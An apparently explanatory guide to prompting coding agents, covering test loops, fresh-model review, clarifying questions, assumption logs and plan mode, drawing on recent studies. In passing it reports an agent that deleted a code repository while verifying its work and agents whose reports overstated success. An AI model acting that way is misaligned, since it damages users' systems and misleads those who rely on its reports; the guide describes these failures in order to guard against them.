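In a task with several stages, each stage's check should pass before the next stage begins. In *FeatureArc*, the pass rate for stages that ended with passing self-tests fell to 24.5% when the previous stage had failed. By contrast, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that models building on their own verified code scored only about one point lower on average than when building on human code.

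### Reasoning effort and the 90-run study

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, July 2026) seems at first to be evidence against giving agents more ways to check their work. Mehta collected 90 runs in which agents built the same web application, a shared board for team retrospectives, from one detailed specification. A human evaluator scored each run on 14 features. When a feature failed, the evaluator described the error to the agent without suggesting a fix, and recorded whether the agent could repair it.

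The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.7. At the "High" reasoning setting, 5 of 18 runs (28%) were perfect on the first try. At "xHigh", the next higher setting, 16 of 18 (89%) were, and the number of corrective messages fell from 16 to 3. The median cost rose by between 9% and 29%, depending on the condition. In six of the 18 runs at each setting, the agent had a browser tool called Playwright, which let it view and operate the finished application. The tool raised the median cost by 42% at High and 68% at xHigh but did not measurably improve the functional score.

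"First try" here means before a person intervened. Every agent could run commands to build and test its work, so the study compares loops with and without a browser. The most common failure was in Docker, which packages a program in a container with what it needs to run. It affected the first attempt in 40 of the 90 runs. A browser can't show why a container fails to build, but Mehta notes that a container build test could in principle have caught these faults.

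The corrective messages support that reading. Agents repaired each of the 40 Docker failures after a single message that only described the error. They could fix the faults but had not seen them, and the evaluator supplied the result of a check that their loop lacked. A prompt that said "build the image, start it and confirm that the home page loads" might have made many of those messages unnecessary, though the study did not test this. The agents would also have needed to run the check on native Windows, as the evaluator did, because some may have worked in a Unix-like environment and a build that passes in one can fail in the other.

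The evidence for more reasoning is strong within this task, but it comes from one application, one model and one evaluator, and the conditions were not randomised. The 18 runs at each setting also exclude six with a short added paragraph requesting a polished design. Including those, 6 of 24 runs were perfect at High and 17 of 24 at xHigh. Extra reasoning is a sensible default when nobody knows what will go wrong, but a targeted check is better for a known risk, such as deployment.

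### Self-checking and a fresh reviewer

Some qualities have no simple test, so the agent or another model has to judge them. An agent reviewing its own code has the same input that led it to write that code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that they often rated code and other output more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier work. The bias was strongest for output they had just produced.

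A fresh reviewer is a separate model call that starts without the conversation that produced the work. Zhang and colleagues compared it with several forms of self-checking on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, using seven coding models. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the share of tasks solved, compared with an agent with no added check.

| Added check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
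|---|---|---|
| General instruction to verify, in the user's message | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| The same instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Self-check when the agent tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a fresh agent | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The instruction in the top row is the one most people can add to a task prompt. The agent had to run the result through its intended interface, inspect the output and fix any defects, but the prompt didn't include a command or an expected result. On average the instruction made almost no difference, so a general request to double-check is a poor substitute for a specific check.

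The reviewer was a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus. It received the task, the agent's changes and, in some versions, the record of the run. It could run its own checks but not edit the work, and the agent then revised the code in response to its findings. Including that revision, the total cost was 1.13 to 1.25 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench and almost unchanged on SWE-bench Verified. Self-checks that rejected the finished work and told the agent to continue cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times the baseline.

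In one example, an agent had to write a search pattern for log lines that contain a date and an internet address. The pattern passed the agent's own tests, but the reviewer tried a line with the date before the address, which the pattern missed. The agent corrected the pattern, which then passed the hidden tests.

Extra checking can also cause damage. In another task, an agent told to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for one more test. This also removed a setting that the solution needed. On a live system, the prompt should therefore limit checks to read-only commands.

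The size of the reviewer's advantage is uncertain because the researchers tested few tasks and chose some of them by how the baseline performed. *Adversarial Review* (2026) found no benefit from ordinary review on short programming problems. With one or two separate reviewers, the pass rate was 75% to 77%, within noise of the rate without review. Its explanation is that a reviewer may approve everything or raise only minor points. *BOBA* also found that lenient reviewers accepted most wrong code, while strict ones rejected about half of the correct code.

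If a strict reviewer checks an agent's work, the agent also needs to be able to try again. In one set of agent runs on SWE-bench Verified that Iyengar analysed, using a model to filter single attempts lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct repairs and nothing replaced them.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the reviewer start from the acceptance criteria, run named checks and try boundary cases. It also warns that a fresh conversation doesn't make the reviewer fully independent, since the agent and the reviewer may share training biases or read the same misleading documentation. Asking the same reviewer repeatedly adds little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), repeated ratings from one model carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

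It is practical to let the agent doing the work run the tests throughout the task, then have a fresh agent review the result once the tests pass. Anthropic also distinguishes the feedback loop, which runs during the work, from the reviewing agent, which does the final check.

### Follow-up from a person

A person can also improve the work by reading the result and replying. The reply may contain evidence, such as "the export still fails with this error", or a requirement that the first prompt left out, such as "it also has to handle refunds". Studies of multi-turn conversations reach different conclusions partly because they test different mixtures of evidence and new requirements.

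The best-known study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), tested what happens when requirements arrive late. It split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including short programs and database queries, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, performance averaged 39% lower than with the full instruction. Giving all the pieces in one message kept 95% of the original performance, so most of the loss came from the timing rather than the rewording.

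The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistaken answers. Even two messages were enough to cause this. Those models are now old, and they were not agents that could run and repair their code. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to recover 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance, but report that leading models still did worse in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones.

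The problem also appears in agents with tools. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) converted 75 detailed coding tasks into conversations. A simulated user began with a vague request, read the agent's changes and introduced further requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it received the full task at the start and 26.7% in conversation. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and its average cost rose from $2.78 to $9.84 per task.

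Among the failures the researchers labelled, forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up about a third of the labels. Another 12% were cases where the simulated user never mentioned a necessary requirement, so part of the drop comes from the simulation. The full-specification results also come from one run per task. Still, these problems can't easily explain a loss of about half.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents solved far more tasks when they had several turns. The 11 agents tested, which included some of the strongest models of late 2026, solved 9.7% to 31.9% of 72 tasks after one turn and 56.9% to 81.9% within eight. GPT-6 Astra went from 12.5% to 81.9%. The benchmark ran its tests after every turn, and the simulated user chose what to mention next partly from the failures. First-turn scores were low partly because the opening request could be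 vague and 22 of the tasks contained a second issue that came up only later.

*SWE-INTERACT* finds that agents do worse when requirements arrive late than when they get the same requirements at the start. *UserSWE* finds that agents' work is better after feedback than before it, but it has no version in which the agent receives the whole task at once, so it doesn't show that a conversation is better than a complete prompt. The feedback also differed, because the user in *SWE-INTERACT* could read the agent's files but not run the tests, while the messages in *UserSWE* drew on test results.

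A failed test gives the agent information that did not exist when the person wrote the prompt, because it depends on the code the agent has since written. A known requirement could have been in the prompt from the start, and if it arrives late the agent may have to undo work that assumed otherwise. The best use of follow-up is therefore to report what happened and leave as few requirements as possible for later. For example:

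> I exported the March orders with your change. The file has 412 rows, but the orders page shows 415. The three missing orders all have refunds. They should appear in the export with a negative amount.

The last sentence adds a requirement, but it includes evidence of where the code falls short. If several requirements have changed, starting a new session with one complete prompt is probably safer than sending another correction. In a test by Laban and Hayashi, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the pieces of a task arrived separately, 76.6% when the user then repeated them all at the end of the conversation, and 90.9% when they were all in a single opening message.

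Clear messages also save some time. When the simulated user in *UserSWE* always described the problem precisely and suggested the correct cause, GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.5 turns on the single-issue tasks instead of 2.9, though one of the four agents tested did slightly worse. Stronger agents need less of this help. *SWE-Together* (2026), which rebuilt 109 tasks from real sessions, found that the agents that solved more tasks needed fewer corrections.

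### Signs that a loop is failing

**Agents sometimes rerun the same check without changing the code.** *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* found that 48% to 73% of repeated test runs came immediately after the previous run. Some were attempts to recover output that had been cut off. The user can prevent these by having the command print failures last or save them to a file. Others had no apparent purpose, because the earlier result was already clear. A rule that ends the loop after several identical failures stops both kinds of repetition.

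**The check gives different results on the same code.** Programmers call such a test flaky. If the weak check in the earlier example also rejected 20% of right attempts, three attempts would end with a right result 66.1% of the time instead of 73.6%. Rerunning the test until it passes is worse, because a wrong change that passes a flaky test 30% of the time has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three runs. The user can detect this by running the suite several times before the agent starts, and can instruct the agent in the prompt to report inconsistent results instead of choosing the passing one.

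A check can also be consistently wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes building a benchmark for reviving old software, reports 28 defects in the benchmark's checks, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. If a capable agent repeatedly fails one test and can explain why its result is right, the user should examine the test before allowing more attempts.

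**Extra rounds use more tokens even when the number of failures stays the same.** Each round adds output that the model must reread. In Mehta's runs, the browser tool raised the median amount of text that Opus 4.7 reread from 2.3 million tokens to between 5.3 and 7.0 million, while the amount it wrote changed little. Anthropic also warns that chaining checks can increase token use. Running the relevant test after each edit and the full suite at the end limits the increase. A spending cap in the harness is more reliable than a limit in the prompt because the agent might miscount its usage.

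**The agent claims a pass but shows no output.** *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 false or unsupported claims that agents made about their work, and 69.3% of them overstated the task's success. The check may not have run at all. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 15% to 34% of the commercial agents' test runs after an edit ended in environment errors, such as a missing package.

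The agent's final report should include the exact command, its exit code and the end of its output. Even real output may predate the last edit, so for important work the user should run the same command again on the finished version, in a clean copy of the project.

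## Asking questions before the work begins

An agent that asks questions before it starts can learn of a requirement the user forgot to mention. If the user supplies it in a follow-up instead, the agent has already built something without it. Before writing the order export that left out refunds, the agent could have asked, "Should refunded orders be in the file?", and the user could have answered in seconds.

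To clarify a task, an agent has to notice that information is missing, ask for it, and use the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested each of these abilities separately.

### How much answers help

The researchers took all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o shorten each description to a summary that conveyed the general problem without the details needed to solve it. Six models then worked under three conditions:

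- **Full:** the agent gets the original description and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask anything.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets only the summary and can't ask anything.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary, and the prompt tells it to question a simulated user, at most three times. The simulated user has the full description and knows which files need to change.

Every model solved significantly more problems with interaction than without it, up to 74% more, but significantly fewer than with the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of the resolve rate it had with the full description. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

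Real users would probably see smaller gains. Their vague reports more often include some code or an error message, which these summaries left out, and unlike simulated users, they can get tired of answering questions.

An agent can ask a question and then not use the answer. When Qwen 3 Coder asked where the relevant files were and the user told it, it often searched the code again and found the same files itself. It solved 52.4% of the problems where it had received the locations and 55.4% of those where it hadn't.

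### Agents often miss the gap

In that experiment, agents were told in the prompt that details were missing. In a second experiment, each agent received either the full description or the summary and had to decide whether to ask questions. With the mildest wording of the prompt, agents were told to ask if anything was unclear. With the strongest, they were told that success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities were worth asking about.

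| Model | Didn't ask when details were missing: mild / strong wording | Asked when nothing was missing: mild / strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at telling the two kinds of description apart without asking more needless questions. With the strong wording, Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything. Only questions from an agent's first three turns count toward the scores, so an agent that spent those turns reading the code and then asked would be scored as if it had missed the gap.

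Stronger models still ask too few questions. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, used tasks from HiL-Bench, a benchmark in which a person holds some of the information the agent needs. In the benchmark's original tests, agents that had all the information from the start solved 80% to 90% of tasks within three attempts, while agents that had to ask for some of it solved about 30% at best. The *HiL Bench* paper says these agents filled the gaps with confident assumptions.

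In the newer runs, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks with its default settings, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Better instructions and an additional tool for asking questions raised these figures to 53% and 15%. Different wording worked for each agent. Telling Codex that it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail the task raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions with that wording, but did better when the instructions no longer let it skip a question because the codebase seemed to imply an answer. Such strict rules suit tasks with known gaps, but would waste the user's time when the prompt is complete.

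Another approach is to take the decision away from the agent that writes the code. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, divided the work between two agents. One explores and edits the project, while the other reads the record of the run and looks for missing information. On shortened SWE-bench Verified problems, the pair reached a resolve rate of 69.40% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that did both jobs. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the revised paper, gives the other figures in this table:

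| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened description, no questions | 54.8% | not given |
| Shortened description, one agent | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Shortened description, separate agent to find gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full description | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three per task. It solved 76.9% of the tasks on which it asked nothing. An agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of the same tasks, so not asking did almost no harm. Kimi K2.6 asked on 87% of tasks, nearly nine questions each, and had the same resolve rate.

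The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the run, when it had probably already built on a guess. The pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages. A user with an ordinary agent can similarly separate finding gaps from solving the task by making the first request only about what is missing: "Read this task and the code it concerns. Tell me what is missing. Don't propose a solution yet." Edwards and Schuster didn't test this simpler version.

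### Why agents seldom ask about rules

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agent's questions would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average for the same task, model and harness under the full prompt. This raised the success rate by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing and 3.1 when they were ambiguous.

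The estimated gain is the share of runs in which the agent asked a question, multiplied by the average improvement in those runs. That improvement was similar in both cases, at about 76 points when the goal was missing and about 65 when the constraints were missing. The total gains differ mainly because agents rarely asked when the constraints were missing. The estimate is generous because it assumes that any question recovers everything the prompt left out, even if the agent asked about something else.

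An agent given a file name but no task stops because it doesn't know what to do next. If the prompt is only missing a rule, the agent keeps working, because the prompt seems complete and the tools respond normally. An agent about to open an account profile, for example, has no reason to suspect that the user would object.

A vague phrase can also hide a gap. When nobody answered the agent's questions, prompts with an ambiguous goal did better than prompts with no goal. With the estimated answers, they did worse, at 31.6% against 36.6%. A vague goal presumably gives the agent enough to start work. Ji and colleagues also saw agents act on vague targets in live operations.

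The user can write known rules into the prompt, but may not be sure which rules matter. In that case, the prompt can ask the agent to list the files, accounts and systems it expects to open or change, then wait for approval. The agent can write that list even if it doesn't suspect that a rule exists, and the user may recognise an entry that should be off limits.

### Which questions are worth asking

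*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studies which missing details in bug reports matter most. The researchers sorted the reports' content into six categories and removed one to three categories at a time. They then ran an agent with the open model Seed OSS 36B on 700 of the reduced descriptions. It solved 23.7% of the problems, compared with 43.8% when it had the full descriptions.

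The researchers then used Shapley values to divide the credit for success among the categories, which is hard because pieces of information overlap. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks with neither an error message nor a statement of the expected behaviour, 40% with the error message alone, 30% with the expected behaviour alone and 44% with both. If the error message comes first, it adds 20 points and the expected behaviour adds 4. In the other order, the expected behaviour adds 10 and the error message 14. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which is 17 points for the error message and 7 for the expected behaviour. These add up to the full gain of 24 points.

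Six categories can be ordered in 720 ways, and the researchers didn't have results for every combination. Instead, they trained a statistical model to predict success from the categories present and divided its predictions among the categories. Error information received 34% of the weight, implementation details 18%, software versions and environment 16%, reproduction steps 14%, expected behaviour 11% and external references 7%.

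This ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The method also measures how strongly a category moved the prediction in either direction, so a large weight doesn't prove that the information helped. Kim and colleagues found that the desired behaviour was the most useful addition to a bug report, but their reduced reports still contained the error messages. Both results therefore fit the advice to supply the error message first and then say what should have happened instead. The results do conflict on environment details, which made no detectable difference in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

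A question about an important detail is useless if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* had GPT-5 check whether the full description contained the answer to each question, as a stand-in for what a user would know. Questions that passed tended to follow four pieces of advice, though the differences were modest:

| Advice | Answerable | Not answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share. | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
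| Ask for a precise fact. | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Ask for something small. | A ten-line script that shows the problem | A description of the whole architecture |
| Ask for something the user can do. | Run the tests and share the output | Predict what would happen after a redesign |

Some answerable questions are still unnecessary when the agent is working inside the project, because it can check the Python version and run the tests itself. Those questions make sense when the failure happened on a machine the agent can't reach. In *Ambig-SWE*, the two Claude Sonnet models read the code before asking and needed about four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder started asking straight away, used six questions, and got only slightly more information.

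More questions don't reliably produce better work. The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to write answerable questions about the categories with the most weight, and tested it on 250 problems. The agent solved 22.4% without questions, 35.6% with answers to GPT-5's questions, 36.8% with answers to CLARITI's, and 41.6% with the full description. CLARITI's questions led to only three more solved problems than GPT-5's, but CLARITI averaged 3.0 questions and GPT-5 averaged 5.1. With questions from a version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4%.

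### Asking before or during the coding

An agent fixing a reported bug can answer many of its questions by reading the existing code, but an agent building new software has to get most of its answers from the client. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some starting files, and can ask a simulated client as many questions as it likes before building the software without further help. A task counts as solved only if the software passes every acceptance test.

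GPT-6 Astra solved 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%, which are too close to rank with confidence. The lowest of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, solved 39%. With two of the models, the researchers also varied what the agent could learn and when:

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The request and files, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions at any time during coding | 26% | 13% |
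| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The figures without questions are so low partly because the tests run each program in an agreed way, with fixed inputs and outputs. An agent that couldn't ask about this might have built a sensible program that didn't work with the tests.

The two middle rows are more surprising, since an agent that can ask at any time has all the same chances to ask as the other one. Li and colleagues suggest that late answers mix with earlier assumptions and half-finished code until the agent confuses old requirements with current ones. The agent that could ask at any time also did worse on a separate quiz about the requirements. This matches the losses that Laban and Hayashi found when requirements arrived one at a time, though only two of the weaker models took this test. Edwards and Schuster got good results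 when agents asked questions in the middle of a run, but their tasks were repairs to existing code, where the agent may have to investigate before it knows what to ask.

The agents started coding before they had asked enough questions. Depending on the model, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by the end of a typical conversation. Agents inferred many of the others, and GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of all individual requirements, but missing even one fails the task. The agents were much better at using what the client told them. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the agent later got it wrong in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases and gave an incomplete account of it in another 2.4% to 14.9%.

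In the real Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, so the client may still not have thought of everything after an early round of questions.

### Requirements the issue never states

Even a carefully written bug report leaves out a lot. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, compared 163 issues from 31 Python and Java projects with the changes developers eventually made. They found an average of 4.5 requirements per issue that mattered to the solution but weren't fully stated.

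In one issue, a program that imports tables removes spaces at the ends of values in tab-separated files, even if the user has switched that option off. The issue doesn't mention that comma-separated files must continue to work as before. An agent that changes code shared by both formats could fix the reported problem but break comma-separated imports.

The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A language model acting as judge attributed failure to a missed requirement in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the agent and model. It classified each failure by the earliest stage that went wrong, so a run with both a misunderstanding and a coding error counted only as a misunderstanding. The agents worked without a user, so the study doesn't show how many of these failures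 they could have prevented by asking a question.

Many of the unstated requirements probably called for a closer look at the project rather than a question. The agents most often recognised the purpose and scope of the change. They did worse on naming conventions, code structure and the exact meaning of data fields. Codex, for example, picked up 42% of the requirements about code structure. A similar feature elsewhere in the code often shows these conventions, so an instruction such as "follow the way the customer export does it" can settle several unstated requirements at once.

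### Requesting questions in the prompt

It is worth telling the agent to ask questions before it starts if the user will be there to answer and a wrong guess would take time to undo. If the agent has a one-in-five chance of guessing wrong and the mistake would take an hour to correct, asking saves twelve minutes of rework on average and takes perhaps one. For a spelling correction, asking would take longer than fixing a wrong guess.

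The prompt should also tell the agent how to choose its questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that collects many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, it chose better questions than three other methods for each of four coding agents. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a useful filter, which is for the agent to consider whether the user would accept any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. For example, most users don't mind what a helper function is called but care whether refunds count as sales.

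For the order export, the request might read:

> Add a button to the orders page that exports one month's orders as a CSV file. Before you edit anything, read the code for the orders page and for the customer export. Then send me up to five questions in one message, most important first. Ask a question only if you can't find the answer in the project and different answers would change what the export does. With each question, give the answer you would otherwise assume. If you have no questions, say so. In the same message, list every file, database and account you expect to open or change. Then wait for my reply.

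The suggested answers save the user effort, because they can reply "yes to all, except 2". They also expose assumptions that the user would have rejected. The sentence about having no questions keeps the agent from inventing some to fill its quota.

An agent building a new program may need to ask questions over several messages, because one answer can raise the next question. *SWE-Clar* instructs the agent to ask about one topic at a time and use each answer to decide what to inspect or ask next. That suits a project worth thousands of dollars, but it would be tedious for a task as small as adding a button.

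### When nobody will answer

In an unattended run, an instruction to ask whenever something is unclear can end the work after a few minutes. The user has to decide in advance what the agent should do about each kind of gap:

| Gap | What the agent should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains the answer. | Look it up and follow it. | The date format in existing exports |
| A wrong choice would be easy to find and change. | Choose, continue and record the choice. | The order of the columns |
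| A wrong choice could damage something or make the result misleading. | Stop that part of the work and report the question. | Which database holds the live orders |

*CodeScout* automates some of the research by exploring the code before the main work begins and turning a vague request into a fuller problem statement. But it can't discover a preference that exists only in the user's head, so the prompt still needs rules for assumptions.

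The export prompt could replace its request for questions with this:

> I can't answer questions during this run. If the code, tests or documentation settle a point, follow them. You may choose the file name, the column order and the position of the button. If something else is unclear, choose the option that changes the least for existing users. But don't guess if two readings would give different order totals, if you can't tell which database is the test copy, or if the work would change or delete existing orders. Don't use any password or token that I haven't named here. If one of these problems comes up, finish the parts that don't depend on it, then stop and tell me what you need to know. A report that ends in a question is acceptable. Whenever you make an assumption, add it to `ASSUMPTIONS.md` before you continue, with what was unclear, what you chose, what you rejected and which code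 depends on it. Begin your final report with the assumption that would cause the most trouble if it were wrong.

An entry in the log might be: "The request doesn't specify which time zone decides an order's month. I used the shop's time zone, as the sales report does, rather than UTC. You can change this in `monthRange` in `export.ts`." The user can check that in half a minute. Without the entry, they might not notice the problem until a customer's order from late on 31 March is counted in April.

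The agent should write each entry as it works, because the details may no longer be in its input by the end of the run.

None of the studies tested an assumption log. The stop rule has indirect support from *ImpossibleBench* and from Gloaguen and colleagues, since most of the agents they tested behaved better when the prompt gave them an acceptable way to stop. Neither the log nor the stop rule can reveal a gap that the agent hasn't noticed. Zhou and colleagues found an average of more than four unstated requirements per issue, so an empty log after a substantial task more likely means that the agent overlooked its own choices than that it made none.

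## Planning before the agent makes changes

If the agent first writes down how it intends to do a task, the user may notice choices that the agent made without realising it. Most coding agents have a plan mode for this, with four stages:

1. **Exploration.** The agent reads the project, runs commands to learn how it works and may ask the user questions.
2. **Plan.** It writes down what it proposes to change and how.
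3. **Approval.** The user accepts the plan, edits it or sends it back with comments.
4. **Execution.** The agent makes the changes.

### What plan mode does to the agent

*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (December 2025), by the programmer Armin Ronacher, describes the feature as a short added prompt, a text file and a few reminders. The prompt prohibited all changes except to one plan file and laid out four phases: understand the request, design an approach, compare the design with the request, and write a final plan that names the important files.

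The model kept its ordinary editing tool and used it to write the plan, which Claude Code stored in a folder users rarely opened. When the plan was ready, the model called another tool that asked the user for approval. Ronacher found nothing except the prompt to stop the model from editing other files. He concluded that users could get similar behaviour, but not the approval screen, by pasting in similar instructions.

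The feature has since gained firmer controls. As of November 2026, Anthropic states that edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan. In most sessions, an automatic classifier also reviews the shell commands the agent runs while exploring. The user can edit the plan in a text editor before the agent proceeds. Plan files now take their names from the user's prompt, which makes them easier to find.

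However, neither the block nor the classifier applies in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass all permission checks. Ronacher normally gave the agent every permission, so his findings may partly reflect this exception as well as the older version.

Other products restrict the agent differently during planning. In Google's Gemini CLI, plan mode limits the agent to read-only tools, according to *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026). Grok Build rejects edits to any file except the plan, but xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that shell commands can still write to files and helper agents can still edit them. The block can also fail. In *System is making changes in Plan mode*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user reported edits before approval, and the reply treated them as a bug to fix.

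These gaps matter most in operations work, where shell commands make the changes directly. A mode that blocks only the editing tools would not stop an agent from restarting a service while it explores. For a live system, the user still needs to give the agent read-only credentials during planning or require approval for every command.

A user who wants the agent to work unattended can approve a plan first and then send it as the task prompt for a new run. Starting a new run also keeps the approaches that the user rejected during planning out of the model's input, as a workshop lesson from the UCSB Library points out. Claude Code has an optional setting that clears the planning conversation when the user approves the plan. Codex can save the plan to a file and clear the conversation too, according to Vaughan's *Agent Plans and the Task Artifact Gap*.

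### What a short plan contains

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for software teams, gives a sample plan of about a dozen lines. It lists the files that change, the order of work, the risks and the proof that the work succeeded. A plan for the order export in the previous section could have the same parts:

> **Plan to export one month's orders as CSV**
>
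> **Files that change**
> - `src/orders/export.ts` (new)
> - `src/orders/OrdersPage.tsx` (button)
> - `tests/orders-export.test.ts` (new)
>
> The customer export stays as it is.
>
> **Order of work**
> 1. Write tests for an ordinary order, a refunded order and an order placed late on 31 March.
> 2. Write the export, using the CSV function from the customer export.
> 3. Add the button and use it to download a file.
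>
> **Risks**
> - The export groups orders by month in the shop's time zone, as the sales report does. If the accountants use UTC, their totals will differ.
> - The export loads the whole month into memory. I haven't checked how large a busy month gets.
>
> **Proof**
> - `npm test` passes.
> - In the test database, the March export has 415 rows, the same number as the orders page.

The file list lets the user notice a missing file or one that doesn't belong. The first risk discloses a choice that would otherwise be hidden, so the user can reject it in one line. The row count in the proof comes from an existing page, so it can reveal an error that the agent repeated in its own tests.

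Anthropic advises revising a plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry it out. This is also a good test of a plan for a new session, since the agent there won't have seen the conversation either.

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi et al., 2026) searched 36,710 GitHub projects and found 85 saved plan files, averaging 876 words. The plans most often contained implementation steps, files and locations, and tests. According to Vaughan's summary, these appeared in 54, 46 and 40 of the files, respectively.

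Vaughan recommends these three items as the minimum for a usable plan. They are sensible, but the study did not measure whether any plan worked. Its sample is also narrow, because 66 of the 85 files come from one project and one contributor added 64 of those. Most users evidently don't update their plans, since 78 of the files appeared in one commit and never changed.

### What happens when the plan itself changes

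The largest experiment on plans varied a general workflow for fixing bugs. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source harness whose standard system prompt contains a four-step plan:

1. Find and read the relevant code.
2. Write a test that reproduces the bug.
3. Fix the code.
4. Run the test again and write further ones to check the fix.

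They used four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro. Each model worked with the standard plan and with seven alternatives. The main results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer for all four models. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small and large for DeepSeek-R1. |
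| No reproduction step | Fewer for all four, with a marked drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. |
| No checking step after the fix | A large drop for GPT-5 mini and a slight one for DeepSeek-V3. |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | A small drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small and a larger one for DeepSeek-V3. |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Almost no effect, except on DeepSeek-R1. |
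| Fix before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 to 196. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small solved moderately fewer. |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all four models. |

Omitting one step from a plan could do more harm than removing the whole plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction step. The models seem to have treated the shorter plan as complete. A written procedure therefore needs to include the checks, even if the agent would normally run them unasked.

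DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate the pattern. When the plan lacked the reproduction step, the model wrote tool requests in the wrong format on 349 problems, and many of those runs ended early. The harmless request for a summary led to the same failure on 413 problems. These failures are weak evidence about planning, but the result doesn't depend on them because the incomplete plans also hurt other models.

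Running the existing tests first hurt DeepSeek-V3 because the long output filled the model's input and the model got drawn into fixing the test setup. A step that is good practice for a human developer can distract an agent if it comes at the wrong point in the run. The summary could not interfere with the repair because it came at the end.

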